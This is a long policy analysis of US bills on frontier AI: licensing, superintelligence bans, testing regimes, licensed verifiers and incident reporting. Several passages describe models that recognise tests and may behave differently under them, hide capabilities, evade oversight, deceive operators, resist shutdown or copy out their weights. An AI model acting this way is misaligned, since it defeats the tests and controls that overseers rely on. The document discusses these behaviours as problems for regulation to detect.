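The pause would last until the department was running and had set its rules and its process for reviewing models. The sponsors' summary contains no end date. The Department of Homeland Security opened within months of Congress passing the law that created it in November 2002, but it consisted largely of existing agencies. A department for AI would have to hire many of its experts from the companies it regulated, and federal rules often take more than a year to write, so a two-year pause would not be surprising.

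A President who wanted to stop AI development could also do so by leaving the department without a head. One who wanted development to resume, as Trump presumably would, could rush out weak rules. The sponsors may see the risk of delay as an advantage, because companies that now resist regulation would have a strong reason to want the regulator in place. Sanders had used the same approach in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in March, which would halt construction of new data centres until Congress enacted legislation protecting the public from AI.

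Individuals who violated the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, twice the maximum in S. 5616. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution and loss of its charter. Since states charter most American companies, the law would need to give a federal court the power to impose this penalty.

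Some people who build these systems support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, which had called for an enforceable agreement with China, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach", Roll Call reported.

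### Khanna's plan for self-improving AI

Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the Sanders-Casar bill, announced plans for a Human Control Over AI Act on 28 September. The bill would ban AI that can improve itself and change its objectives without human input, at least until federal safeguards exist. A new agency would write safety rules, and independent auditors inside every frontier lab would report to it, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. Developers could face criminal charges for disabling safeguards or knowingly deploying an unauthorised system. On 18 November, Crowell & Moring still described the bill as planned.

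The phrase "without human input" will be hard to define. AI companies already use models to write code for the next model, and people approve the results with varying amounts of care. The ban would be easy to avoid if one approval a month counted as human input, but it could stop much of the ordinary work at these companies if every change needed a person who understands it. Auditors inside the labs could at least see how closely people review the changes, which an agency that waits for a release notice could not.

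On 4 December, Khanna listed a global pause on self-improving AI and another on artificial general intelligence among his principles for a treaty with China, but conceded that a comprehensive treaty "will not happen tomorrow", according to EdexLive's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI*.

**How prior permission would work in four proposals**

| Proposal | What the government controls | Who decides | Standard | If the government does not act |
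|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework, 2023 | Work on advanced or high-risk models | New independent body | Developer maintains the required safety programmes | Company has no licence |
| Romney framework, April 2024 | Release of each frontier model | Not settled | Sufficient safeguards against four extreme risks | Company may not release |
| S. 5616, December 2024 | Release, by veto | Under Secretary in Commerce | Listed risks "insufficiently mitigated" | Company may release |
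| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Development and release of advanced AI; superintelligence always forbidden | New Department of AI | Rules that the department would write | Pause continues, or company may not release |

### The case for asking first

Supporters of licensing point out that some harms cannot be undone. A court can award damages for injuries from a faulty product, but it can't recall published model weights or a pathogen that has begun to spread. Sanders told reporters that AI could cause a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic.

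Lawsuits may also give companies too little reason to be careful. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that regulation has an advantage when the harm could exceed what the injurer can pay, or when victims are unlikely to sue successfully. Suppose a release has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, which is an expected damage of $1 billion. A company with $50 billion in assets can lose only those assets, so its expected loss is at most $50 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $200 million on tests that removed the danger, even though they would save society five times their cost, but a regulator could require them.

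Liability still has one advantage in Shavell's account, because the company usually knows more about its product than an official does. Licensing tries to use that knowledge by making the company produce the evidence. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, made a similar case for frontier models, arguing that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after deployment, and that capabilities spread quickly once a model is out. The paper considered licensing one way to enforce safety standards but warned that licensing could slow innovation.

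The burden of proof matters most when tests are inconclusive, as they often will be. If experts could not agree whether a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon, a licensing agency could refuse a licence because the developer had not shown the model to be safe. Under S. 5616, the Under Secretary would instead have to determine that the risk was insufficiently mitigated, so the same uncertainty would help the developer. When Romney and his colleagues dropped the licence, they gave up much of what attracts supporters to prior permission, but made their bill easier for companies to accept.

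Casar argued that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is true of aviation and medicine, but companies have always released most software without asking anyone's permission. The disagreement is partly about whether AI is more like aviation and medicine or more like most software.

### What should an applicant have to prove?

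The value of a licence depends on the quality of the test behind it. Drug regulators can compare patients who took a drug with those who didn't, but a general-purpose model has no fixed use, and testers who find no dangerous ability may have asked the wrong questions. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), Neel Guha and colleagues doubted that regulators had the technical standards and expertise that AI licensing would need.

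The sponsors of S. 5616 answered this by requiring an official to decide only whether a model's safeguards against a short list of threats were sufficient, not whether the model was safe in general. That is more manageable, at least for chemistry and biology, where testers can compare people working with and without a model. This approach works poorly for the Sanders-Casar bill, which depends on the much vaguer idea of superintelligence.

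House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress was "obviously less qualified" than AI developers to understand the technology, according to Common Dreams. But Congress created an agency with scientists to test new drugs, and S. 5616 would require the same kind of expertise. Johnson's objection is stronger against definitions that Congress writes into the statute, because those can go out of date before anyone amends them.

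### Delay and competition with China

Under S. 5616, a company that lost at every stage could wait 90 days for the first review, 90 for the second and 90 for the appeal to the Secretary. Two five-day periods for notices bring the total to 280 days, by which time competitors might have released a better model. The process could take longer, because the first 90 days begin only when the Under Secretary accepts the notice, and the bill sets no deadline for acceptance.

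Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how well the review catches dangerous models. In the earlier example, a review that caught half of them would prevent $500 million in expected damage. If waiting cost the company and its customers $600 million, the review would do more harm than good. A better test or a greater danger would change the result, so people who disagree about the size of the risk rarely agree about licensing.

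Johnson fears the whole country would fall behind. When Lieu called for lawmakers to return for emergency legislation, Johnson said, "We will lose the race to China", according to the Los Angeles Times. Sanders and Casar reply that the United States should seek international agreements against superintelligence and use export controls to stop others from building it. But their pause would begin in the United States without waiting for an agreement, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to that. Export controls can slow a rival that needs American chips, though probably not for as long as an open-ended pause might last.

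The objection is weaker against S. 5616. Its review is optional, most models would presumably be released without one, and a ban on release would not stop the company from continuing its research. A ban might even keep a dangerous capability away from China, since a foreign government can copy published weights for free.

### Who gains from a licence?

Licensing could favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and safety teams that start-ups often can't. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2023 that licensing would concentrate the industry further and wouldn't keep dangerous models out of circulation, because training costs keep falling. They preferred defending the likely targets of misuse. Critics also pointed out that Altman called for licensing when his company was already ahead.

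Trump made nearly the opposite complaint in September 2026, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", WLRN reported. The two complaints could both be right about different rules, since a routine licence with high paperwork costs protects the leading companies, while a ban on their next generation of models hurts them most.

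S. 5616 includes a statement that new requirements should "not bar new entrants", but the statement is not binding. In practice, small companies would be protected by the compute threshold and by not needing a positive decision before release. Blumenthal and Hawley were more worried that the industry would influence its regulator, so they proposed conflict-of-interest rules. Those rules might make it harder to recruit people who understand frontier models, since most of those people have worked for the companies being regulated.

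### Could a licence violate free speech?

The First Amendment makes it especially hard for the government to require permission before someone speaks. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film censorship system because it did not provide prompt review by a judge. The Court said a censor must go to court promptly and prove that the film is unprotected. If that rule applied to AI models, S. 5616 would be hard to defend, because its first review could last 90 days, its only appeal is to a cabinet secretary, and a developer who wanted a judge to review the decision would have to file a separate lawsuit.

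Developers have some basis for claiming First Amendment protection. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It is less clear that this reasoning covers model weights, since people don't read them to learn an author's ideas. People do read the text a model produces, but in 2025, at an early stage of a case against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that its chatbot's output was speech.

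The best precedent for defending licensing is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld a ban on posting it, because the law was aimed at what the program did. A government lawyer could defend a veto on a model that breaks into computers in the same way. This defence is harder to make when the danger is information. The S. 5616 evaluation tests whether a model produces outputs that pose a biological or chemical risk, and an official can hardly judge that without looking at what the outputs tell the reader. The government would then have to justify the restriction by the seriousness of the threat, which should be easier for working instructions to make a pathogen than for general scientific advice.

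## Testing, certification and outside audits

A licence needs a standard that a model can fail and an official whose permission the company must get before release. Most federal proposals lack at least one of these. They require someone to check the model or its developer, but let the developer decide whether to release the model. That makes the proposals easier to defend against a free-speech challenge, but it also means the developer can release a model that does badly in testing.

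Some bills have the developer do the checking, one gives the job to the Department of Energy, and another gives it to private firms licensed by the government.

### Companies that certify themselves

Organisations would certify their own systems under the Thune-Klobuchar bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023*. The bill covers uses such as running a power grid, not frontier models as such, but Congress could apply self-certification to those models too.

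The bill takes its method and some of its wording from car safety law. The Department of Transportation sets safety standards, and manufacturers certify that their cars meet them. No American agency approves the safety of a new car before it goes on sale, but the department later buys some cars to test and can order a recall.

In the AI version, the Commerce Secretary would write standards for testing and evaluating critical-impact systems, advised by a committee of up to 15 people from companies, universities, consumer groups and other bodies. An organisation that used such a system would then certify to the Secretary that it met the standards. It could not certify this if reasonable care would have shown the statement to be false or misleading, so it could not protect itself by avoiding tests that might reveal problems.

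The standards could take years to come into force. The Secretary would have a year to write a three-year plan and could not issue any standard before submitting it. Each standard would normally take effect at least 180 days after it was issued. If the Secretary used the full year, the first standard could apply about 18 months after enactment, and one issued at the end of the plan would apply after about four and a half years.

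The bill also requires a risk assessment at least 30 days before release. But the organisation has 90 days after finishing the assessment to submit its report, so the report could legally arrive as late as 60 days after release. Even if the report arrived earlier, the Secretary could not use it to block the release.

If a system failed to meet a standard, the Secretary would order the organisation to fix it. The organisation would have ten days to report what had gone wrong and what it had done to fix it. If the repair was inadequate, the Secretary could take enforcement action. The original text capped the fine at the greater of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction involved. It also let the Secretary ban an organisation that intentionally broke the rules from deploying critical-impact systems. The bill does not require anyone outside the organisation to confirm before release that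 a system meets the standard.

The Senate Commerce Committee's 2024 rewrite of the bill changed the heading "Self-Certification of Compliance" to "Certification of Compliance", but the organisation would still have made the declaration itself. The rewrite did require the Secretary's plan to include a way to determine compliance, which could have led to outside checks.

Self-certification works for cars partly because a government tester can crash the same model into the same barrier and get much the same result. The Thune-Klobuchar bill requires standards "stated in objective terms", which is feasible for the error rate of a facial recognition system. An objective standard is much harder to write for whether a model would help someone build a weapon, because the answer depends on how hard the testers try.

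### The Senate draft of 2026

Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz had not published the text of their revised bill by 14 September, according to Stan, and do not appear to have done so since. The known details come from a Reuters report, whose sources were two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks.

The aides said developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. This duty could apply much sooner than the rules in the 2023 bill because no agency would have to write technical standards first. But a company may not learn whether it did enough until a court or regulator judges it.

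The draft would let the government block unsafe models, reversing the limit in the earlier bill. A company could challenge a decision to block its model in federal court. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have, and the reported terms include no test for "unsafe" or waiting period for companies.

They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. If adopted, that requirement would leave little self-certification in the new bill.

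### Mandatory tests without a pass mark

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, S. 2938, would give the Energy Secretary 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Every developer of a covered model would have to take part and, on request, hand over whatever the program needed, which could include the model's code, training data, weights and architecture details.

The department would use red teams about as skilled as sophisticated attackers to try to get past each model's safeguards. It would also collect data on how likely each model was to be involved in an "adverse AI incident". That term includes loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure and attempts to deceive the model's operators. It also includes a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. It is hard to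 see how a laboratory test could measure a model's effect on the labour market.

The bill does not require a model to pass the tests. After testing, the developer would receive a report on the risks, and the department would recommend ways to contain them. The developer could legally release the model even if the report identified serious risks, as long as it had taken part in the testing and handed over what the department requested.

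The bill does not provide for an approval, require the department to finish testing before release, or set a deadline for the tests. A developer whose model was still being tested could argue that it was taking part in the programme and could therefore release the model. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* makes the bill sound stricter than it is, describing it as forcing developers to submit models for testing before they reach the market and referring to "pre-market approvals".

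The department would still have some influence over when a model launches. If it asked for a large set of training data a week before the planned date, the developer could not legally launch until it complied. An official worried about a model could keep asking for more information, although each request would have to be necessary for the programme. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" because it penalises developers that withhold information, even though it gives the department no formal power to regulate them.

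The fine of at least $1 million a day would also apply to a developer that refused to cooperate but had not released anything. The department could therefore ask to test a model that a company used only internally, but it could not stop the company from using the model.

Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on standards, certification and licensing. The programme would also develop options for managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, including "potential nationalization". The Secretary could propose these measures to Congress but not impose them. The Secretary would update the plan every year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The sponsors' approach is to collect evidence now and let a later Congress decide whether to require licences.

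Under the bill, the test reports would go to the developers and the annual plan to Congress. No clause requires the department to publish either, and some of the testing would be classified. But Blumenthal said the bill would give the public information about AI models, according to Biometric Update.

Handing over weights also creates another copy that could be stolen. The bill has no specific rules on how the department should store the weights or who may use them, a surprising omission given how much a foreign government might want them.

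### Tests that a company can refuse

Other proposals would write the government's AI testing institute into law without requiring anyone to use it. The Biden administration set up the institute at NIST in 2023, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Because it exists only by executive decision, a later administration could easily close it.

Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, tried to make the centre permanent. GovInfo's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) lists seven other sponsors, including Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. The Commerce Committee approved the bill and nine others on AI just before the August 2024 recess, according to Mondaq's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills*. The Great American AI Act draft would also formally establish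 the centre, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, but other parts of the draft would impose mandatory duties on developers.

A bad result in a voluntary test has no legal effect. The tests can still be useful, because developers usually want to know about flaws that let users bypass a model's safeguards, and government testers gain experience. But a company can decline to submit the model that worries officials most, or submit it too late for the results to matter.

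Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, went further in his 2025 "AI for America" plan. It raised the possibility of requiring government agencies to red-team products before release, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals*, but he had not turned the idea into a bill.

### Private assessors with a government licence

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have private firms carry out two checks. A large frontier developer would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it follows that framework. A very large developer would also have to hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough, and that organisation could consider the framework dangerous even if the auditor reported full compliance.

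Only the verifier would need a licence. An applicant would send the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, and how it would prescribe corrections and keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary could license the applicant only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate.

The developer would have to give its verifier timely access to staff, systems and unredacted records, including for models it used only internally. The developer could impose narrow rules to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. In its report, the verifier would have to describe any material limits on its access.

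The assessment would then run as follows:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The report lists any weaknesses and the corrections needed.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier what it has done or intends to do about them.
3. Within seven days of receiving that reply, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
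4. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary the main findings and the verifier's opinion.

If new information or capabilities overturned an earlier finding, the verifier would have seven days to send a supplemental report. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time.

According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's summary, verifiers judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This benchmark could permit great danger. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model would pass. It would pass even if the developer could halve the chance of disaster for $100 million and chose not to, because the benchmark compares total benefits with total risk without requiring further precautions that are worth their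 cost. Regulations on how verifiers conduct assessments could make the test stricter, but the definition itself is in the statute.

### After a bad assessment

The bill does not make clear what would happen if the verifier found the developer's response inadequate. It sets fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access, failing to respond or misrepresenting the facts, but no clause plainly requires the developer to make the verifier's corrections. One passage refers to "corrective action obligations", and the Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. A court might therefore uphold a rule that made the corrections compulsory, though the developer would argue that failing to make them is not among the listed violations that carry a fine.

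The annual audit has firmer consequences, because the bill requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. A company that promised to test every model for biological risks but skipped one could be fined up to $1 million a day. This gives companies a reason to promise less, though the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks.

If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could consider an emergency order. A model that failed the benchmark but posed no imminent risk could stay on sale.

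**What a bad result would lead to**

| Proposal | Who checks | Standard | Consequence of a bad result | Can the result block release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thune-Klobuchar bill (S. 3312) | Organisation using the system | Commerce Department standards | Order to fix the system, then enforcement | No advance check |
| Senate draft, 2026 | Not settled | Not published | Government may block release, subject to court challenge | Yes, according to Senate aides |
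| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) | Government institute, if the company agrees | Voluntary | None in law | No |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Energy Department | None | Report to the developer; findings inform advice to Congress | No |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Private auditor | Developer's own framework | Possible fines for breaking the framework | No |
| FRONTIER Act, verification | Licensed verifier | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Recommended corrections | Only through an emergency order |

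### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Under the FRONTIER Act, each very large developer would choose and pay its own verifier. Credit-rating agencies worked under the same arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage securities and could switch to another agency if they disliked the rating.

The pressure could be worse in AI because verifiers would have so few clients. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor of the bill, said in a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that it focuses on "only the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models. If six developers paid equal fees and were split evenly among three verifiers, a verifier that lost one client would lose half its income from this work.

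The bill has several protections against developers' influence over verifiers and auditors. The verifier's report reaches the Under Secretary at the same moment as the developer, so the developer cannot ask for changes to the final version before officials see it. Verifiers must disclose their funding and check their own staff for conflicts of interest, but the bill leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers to the Under Secretary. For the annual audit, the bill itself forbids the auditor and the developer to have a financial interest in each other and bars any payment that depends on the result.

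The Under Secretary must also revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out not to meet the benchmark, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer did not make. Fathom, an organisation that promotes this model of regulation, argues that revocation makes verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". The threat of revocation would give verifiers a reason to report problems, but catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier might not be found out for years. If it approved a model with a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, there would be a 90% chance of no disaster in the first decade, so the Under Secretary would need another way to discover the bad work.

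An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how to make outside audits more accurate. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed this system for a randomly selected group of factories by assigning the auditors at random, paying them from a common fund and having other people repeat some of the measurements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports that these auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and that the factories reduced their pollution.

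The FRONTIER Act includes only part of this remedy. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings, and the wording seems to let a different verifier do it. But the developer would still choose its regular verifier and pay it directly. Congress could fix this by collecting a fee from developers and letting the Under Secretary assign the verifiers. That would probably require amending the bill, which requires the developer to retain a verifier itself.

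The bill makes licensed verifiers immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model they assessed. The exception is for death or serious injury caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A small firm could hardly insure itself against a billion-dollar claim, so without immunity there might be no verifiers. But immunity also removes most of the threat of lawsuits, which is one of the main reasons auditors in other industries are careful.

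Government testing has the advantage that the Energy Department would not depend on developers for business. But an administration that wanted models released quickly could tell the department to ask for little and test lightly.

### Finding people who can do the work

The best argument for self-certification is that developers know their own models, and any outside assessor has to compete with them for a small group of experts.

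The Energy Department already runs some of the world's most capable supercomputers and has experience in national security research, as Biometric Update notes. Its weapons laboratories also employ people who can judge whether a model's advice on nuclear materials would work. But S. 2938 provides no new money, so the department would have to take staff and computer time from other projects unless Congress appropriated funds separately.

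Supporters of the FRONTIER Act think private firms can recruit more easily. Policy Gradients, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says the bill would use the expertise and greater capacity of the industry's specialists, while the Commerce Department would set the licensing criteria. A verifier could subcontract part of an assessment, for example to a biosecurity laboratory, but would remain responsible for the result.

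It is uncertain whether enough of these specialists exist. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a member of Fathom who helped develop the verification model concedes that only a few independent laboratories do this work and that they are "nowhere near the science serious oversight needs". The same person argues that a market for verifiers would help develop the science. That may be true in the long run, but the bill requires the Under Secretary to find each applicant's methods adequate before granting a licence.

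If the science is not ready, an honest Under Secretary might not license any verifiers. The duty to hire a verifier would then never begin, because it starts a year after the first licence goes to a verifier that can take on a client. Even without such a delay, writing the licensing rules could take 180 days, so the first developer might not need a verifier until about 18 months after enactment. An Under Secretary who wanted the system to start sooner might accept weak applicants. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on the number, capacity and independence of verifiers, so Congress would learn of any shortage.

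### What a test can miss

Even an honest, expert tester can miss a rare failure. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 conversations would have about a 90% chance of finding nothing. If the public then had ten million conversations with the model each day, the failure would occur in about 1,000 of them. Daniel Ho of Stanford University told lawmakers that testing before release "is important, but it is not enough", according to Biometric Update. He wanted them to add a system for reporting harmful events, which S. 2938 lacks.

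A harder problem is a model that behaves well because it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only then. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. A language model might do something similar without anyone programming it to.

Models could already recognise many tests in 2025. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked them which were which. The best model would rank a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model has to recognise a test before it can behave differently in one, but this result does not show that the models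 changed their behaviour.

S. 2938 addresses the problem of models hiding their abilities during tests more directly than the other bills. Its definition of "scheming behavior" includes a model hiding its capabilities, so the Energy Department would have to look for this. Access to the weights would help, because testers could train a copy of the model further to bring out hidden abilities, or study the model's internal calculations while it answered. The bill also calls for "blind model evaluations" where feasible, but does not explain what should be hidden or from whom. In most fields, a blind test hides a product's maker from the evaluators, which prevents favouritism but would not stop a model from recognising that it was being tested.

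The Thune-Klobuchar bill would instead require an organisation to update its risk assessment at least every two years, which is a long time in AI. The organisation would also have to report significant deviations from expected performance.

The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would be better able to notice a difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use, because they would monitor the company continuously and could examine its records as well as its models. Like the researchers who measured Volkswagen's emissions on the road, they could check how a model behaves outside the test. This might require them to read customers' private conversations. The confidentiality rules that a developer may impose on its verifier cover trade secrets and business information, but do not mention customers' privacy.

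## Reporting and disclosure

Reporting laws require the developer to supply information itself, whereas tests and audits rely on someone examining the model or its developer. The developer may have to send regular reports to an agency, publish documents, or tell officials about an incident soon after discovering it.

### Regular reports to the government

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, created the first general federal duty on AI developers to report regularly on their models. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly trained models that could pose a serious risk to security, according to Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023). The companies had to tell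 the department about:

- training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company kept them secure;
- how the model performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to meet its safety objectives.

Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of the largest computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power.

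Biden did this without a new law. According to the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, he relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that gives the President powers to secure the nation's defence. The Act lets the government demand information from companies about the industries that defence depends on. Anyone who wilfully refuses can face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Critics thought Biden was stretching a law about military supplies to regulate software.

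The Commerce Department surveyed developers in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. Every quarter, a company would have to notify the department's Bureau of Industry and Security if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within the next six months. Because the rule covered planned runs, officials would often have learned of a model before it was trained. The company would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. The bureau expected no more than 15 companies to meet the thresholds.

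Commerce never finished the rule. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. This ended the instruction to collect reports, and no other general federal rule required developers to share their red-team results. The Defense Production Act did not change, so a later President could try the same approach as long as the Act's powers to collect information remained in force.

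The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would require large developers to send quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, unless the Under Secretary agrees to another schedule. The bill doesn't require reports on planned training runs, so officials might first hear of a model after the company has started using it.

Large developers would also have to file a statement each year naming their main owners and contacts, and could not develop or operate a frontier model without one. This resembles a licence, but the bill does not expressly allow the Under Secretary to reject a complete and truthful statement. The fine for operating without a statement is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is very little for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI.

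### What the public would see

Democrats Anna Eshoo of California and Don Beyer of Virginia introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act in December 2023. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to write rules on what developers must publish, including the sources of their training data, the computing power they used, and each model's purposes and known limitations. Developers would also describe how a model performed in tests and their precautions for questions on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity.

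The bill covers models with more than 30,000 monthly users or 100,000 monthly outputs, thresholds that many small companies could reach. It might not cover a far more capable model that a company hasn't released. The sponsors were mainly concerned with people affected by released models, such as authors who want to know whether a company trained on their books.

The FRONTIER Act would require disclosures about catastrophic risk. Large developers would have to publish a framework explaining how they decide that a capability is dangerous, test for it, protect model weights, and choose whether to release a model or use it internally. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, would have to publish a report on each new model by the time of its release. The report would include the results of any risk assessments done under the company's framework and the extent to which outsiders took part.

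A company that made a significant change to its framework would have 30 days to publish its reasons. It could therefore drop an optional test, release a model the next day and explain the decision a month later, although the report on the model might show that the test was not run.

Companies could redact trade secrets, security details and their methods of preventing risks. They would have to explain each redaction and send the Under Secretary the full version. The bill would also forbid a developer from knowingly misleading readers in its report on a model. That clause doesn't apply to the framework, but the FTC could probably treat false statements in the framework as a deceptive practice under existing law.

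A duty to publish can conflict with the First Amendment because it forces a company to speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require factual, uncontroversial information in advertising. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that its opinion on the chance of a catastrophe is just as contested. The government could more easily defend a requirement to list the tests the developer ran.

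Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, said the break-in at Hugging Face was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). But the bill would keep the developer's report of such an incident confidential. Starting by January 2028, Congress would receive an annual summary without the companies' names.

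### Moran's incident reporting bill

Nathaniel Moran introduced H.R. 9477, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), on 25 June 2026, four weeks before he and Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill has no compute threshold. Instead, the Commerce Secretary would have 180 days to decide which models and developers could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Those developers would have to report:

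- behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access;
- theft of model weights, a credible attempt to steal them, or a model's own attempt to copy its weights out;
- capabilities that could seriously help someone attack important software or infrastructure;
- evidence that a model can, unprompted, greatly speed up AI research, if the developer has reason to think this could seriously affect national security or public safety;
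- capabilities that could help people get chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons they could not otherwise obtain;
- near misses, in which one of these things was reasonably likely to happen and only luck, or something else unrelated to the developer's safeguards, prevented it;
- anything else the Secretary adds by regulation.

The list includes what a model can do as well as what it has done. If a company found in a private test that its model could break into widely used industrial software, it might have to report this even if the model had never attacked anyone.

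The near-miss clause is narrow. It would not apply if a company's filter stopped a user at the last moment from getting help with a weapon, because a safeguard had worked. This spares companies from reporting every blocked request, but officials would learn little about which safeguards work. The voluntary federal guidance of October 2026 on loss of control has a broader definition. It includes any event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

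A developer would have to report one of these incidents within seven days of when it knew, or reasonably believed, that the incident had happened. The Secretary could shorten this deadline, and would have to do so when there was an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The report would cover what happened, when the developer discovered it, the suspected cause and any safeguard that had failed. The developer would send updates as it learned more.

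Commerce would then inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours if there was an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days otherwise. In his announcement, which appears in the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, Moran also promises 48-hour notice of evidence that a model can improve itself, but the bill sets that deadline only if the danger is imminent or ongoing.

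The reports would be exempt from federal and state freedom of information laws. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company in a lawsuit or prosecution, and no government could use the information to regulate or penalise the company. The bill makes exceptions for enforcing the reporting duty and for dealing with a risk to national security or public safety. An injured person could still sue with evidence from elsewhere, such as the company's ordinary computer logs, because the bill protects only material that the company created solely for the report.

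Commerce could inspect records, issue subpoenas and, after a hearing, fine a company up to $2 million for each day it broke the rules.

### Three deadlines

The *AI Kill Switch Act* has the longest deadline of the three House bills that require incident reports.

**Deadlines for reporting an incident**

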